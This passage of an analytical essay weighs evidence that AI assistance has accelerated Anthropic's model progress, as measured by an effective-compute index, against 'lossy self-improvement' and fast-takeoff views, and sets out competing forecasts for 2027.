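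An upward bend in the AECI line therefore means that effective compute's exponential growth has sped up. If the line keeps bending upwards, effective compute grows faster than any single exponential.

Other Anthropic measures make the acceleration look larger. The number of code changes merged each day grew twelvefold between May and September, while AECI, at its recent trend, would have gained about ten points over the same period. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up the same piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic warns that this multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that it doesn't translate into faster training in practice.

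The conversion to effective compute also gives a reason to doubt the 1.9. If Anthropic's training compute grew fourfold a year in both periods, better methods must account for the rest, which is a factor of 2.5 a year before October 2025 and almost 22 a year since. The highest published estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues mention is tenfold a year. Anthropic may really have achieved twice that, but perhaps some of the gain came from training models on tasks like those in the benchmarks, or from letting them use more compute while answering, neither of which would necessarily help much with designing the next model.

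### What the finding does to each side

METR's result is hard to reconcile with some of what Lambert has written. In April 2025 he expected no obvious acceleration, and as late as September 2026 he thought AI assistance was closer to a way of sustaining progress as costs rose exponentially. If that were all AI did, AECI would have kept rising by about 15 points a year. AI did more than sustain the old trend, unless the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range or AI caused little of it.

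The evidence is still consistent with the broader idea of lossy self-improvement. In March, Lambert predicted "a year (or more) of rapid progress" in Interconnects, and a single step up in pace fits that well. A rise from 15 points a year to 29, with no further acceleration, is what one would expect if agents removed the work of implementing ideas and research then ran into the next constraint. A pace that kept rising would not fit the idea, because it would mean the gains were compounding despite the friction.

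Lambert's September essay, published seven weeks before the assessment, comes close to answering it. He wrote that a podcast with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had made him appreciate how much companies could accelerate in the short term by running huge numbers of agents. He considers such steps fairly predictable and warned against confusing them with the results of recursive self-improvement. On this reading, much of Anthropic's doubled pace came from using more inference compute, which the company can't keep multiplying forever. This explanation is reasonable, but we would still need to see the pace level off over the next year.

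The assessment supports the part of the argument for a fast takeoff that was easiest to doubt. AI now appears to speed up the improvement of models and not just the writing of code. Many informed people had expected a smaller effect. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The public evidence gives much less support to the further claim that this speedup will lead to further speedups.

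The rough test by Cunningham and colleagues even points the other way. They calculated that each point on the Epoch index has to add about 15% to research effort for progress to accelerate by itself. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in April and, in informal polls, about twelvefold in October. At the recent trend, AECI rose by about 14.5 points in those six months, so the uplift grew by

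$$\frac{\ln(12/4)}{14.5}\approx 0.076$$

or about 8% per point, half of what the test requires. The true figure for research effort is probably lower, since experiments need compute as well as labour. But the required figure falls to about 7% if algorithms improve tenfold a year, so this can't rule out a loop that is already strong enough. The polls, in which staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, are also a poor basis for a precise growth rate.

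### What each view predicts for 2027

Neither Lambert nor the AI Futures Project has published a forecast for AECI, but their views imply different things for it. These are the gains from October 2026 under three assumptions about the pace:

| Pace of progress | Gain by April 2027 | Gain by October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the old rate | 7.5 points | 15 points |
| Stays at the recent rate | 14.5 points | 29 points |
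| Doubles smoothly every twelve months | 17 points | 42 points |

Lossy self-improvement fits either of the first two rows. The second is probably closer to what Lambert now expects, given his October forecast of rapid efficiency gains over the next few years. A fast takeoff requires at least the third, and Cotra's naive extrapolation goes well beyond it. If the pace doubles with every 15 points of progress, Anthropic would gain 45 points in ten and a half months.

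Scores from the spring of 2027 may do little to settle whether progress has sped up. By April the second and third rows differ by less than three points, and dprkay finds gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between models that appeared on the same date and probably came from the same pretraining run. One strong release could therefore make a steady pace look like a takeoff, and a weak one could hide an acceleration. By October the difference is 13 points, which is large enough to see, provided Anthropic still has benchmarks hard enough to measure it and is willing to publish scores for the models its staff are using.

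Anthropic's figures for how much of its research it has automated offer an earlier test. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Lambert expects people to keep forming the hypotheses and choosing the large bets. If Claude were leading the research by mid-2027, he would be wrong about the bottleneck he relies on most, even if AECI were still rising in a straight line.
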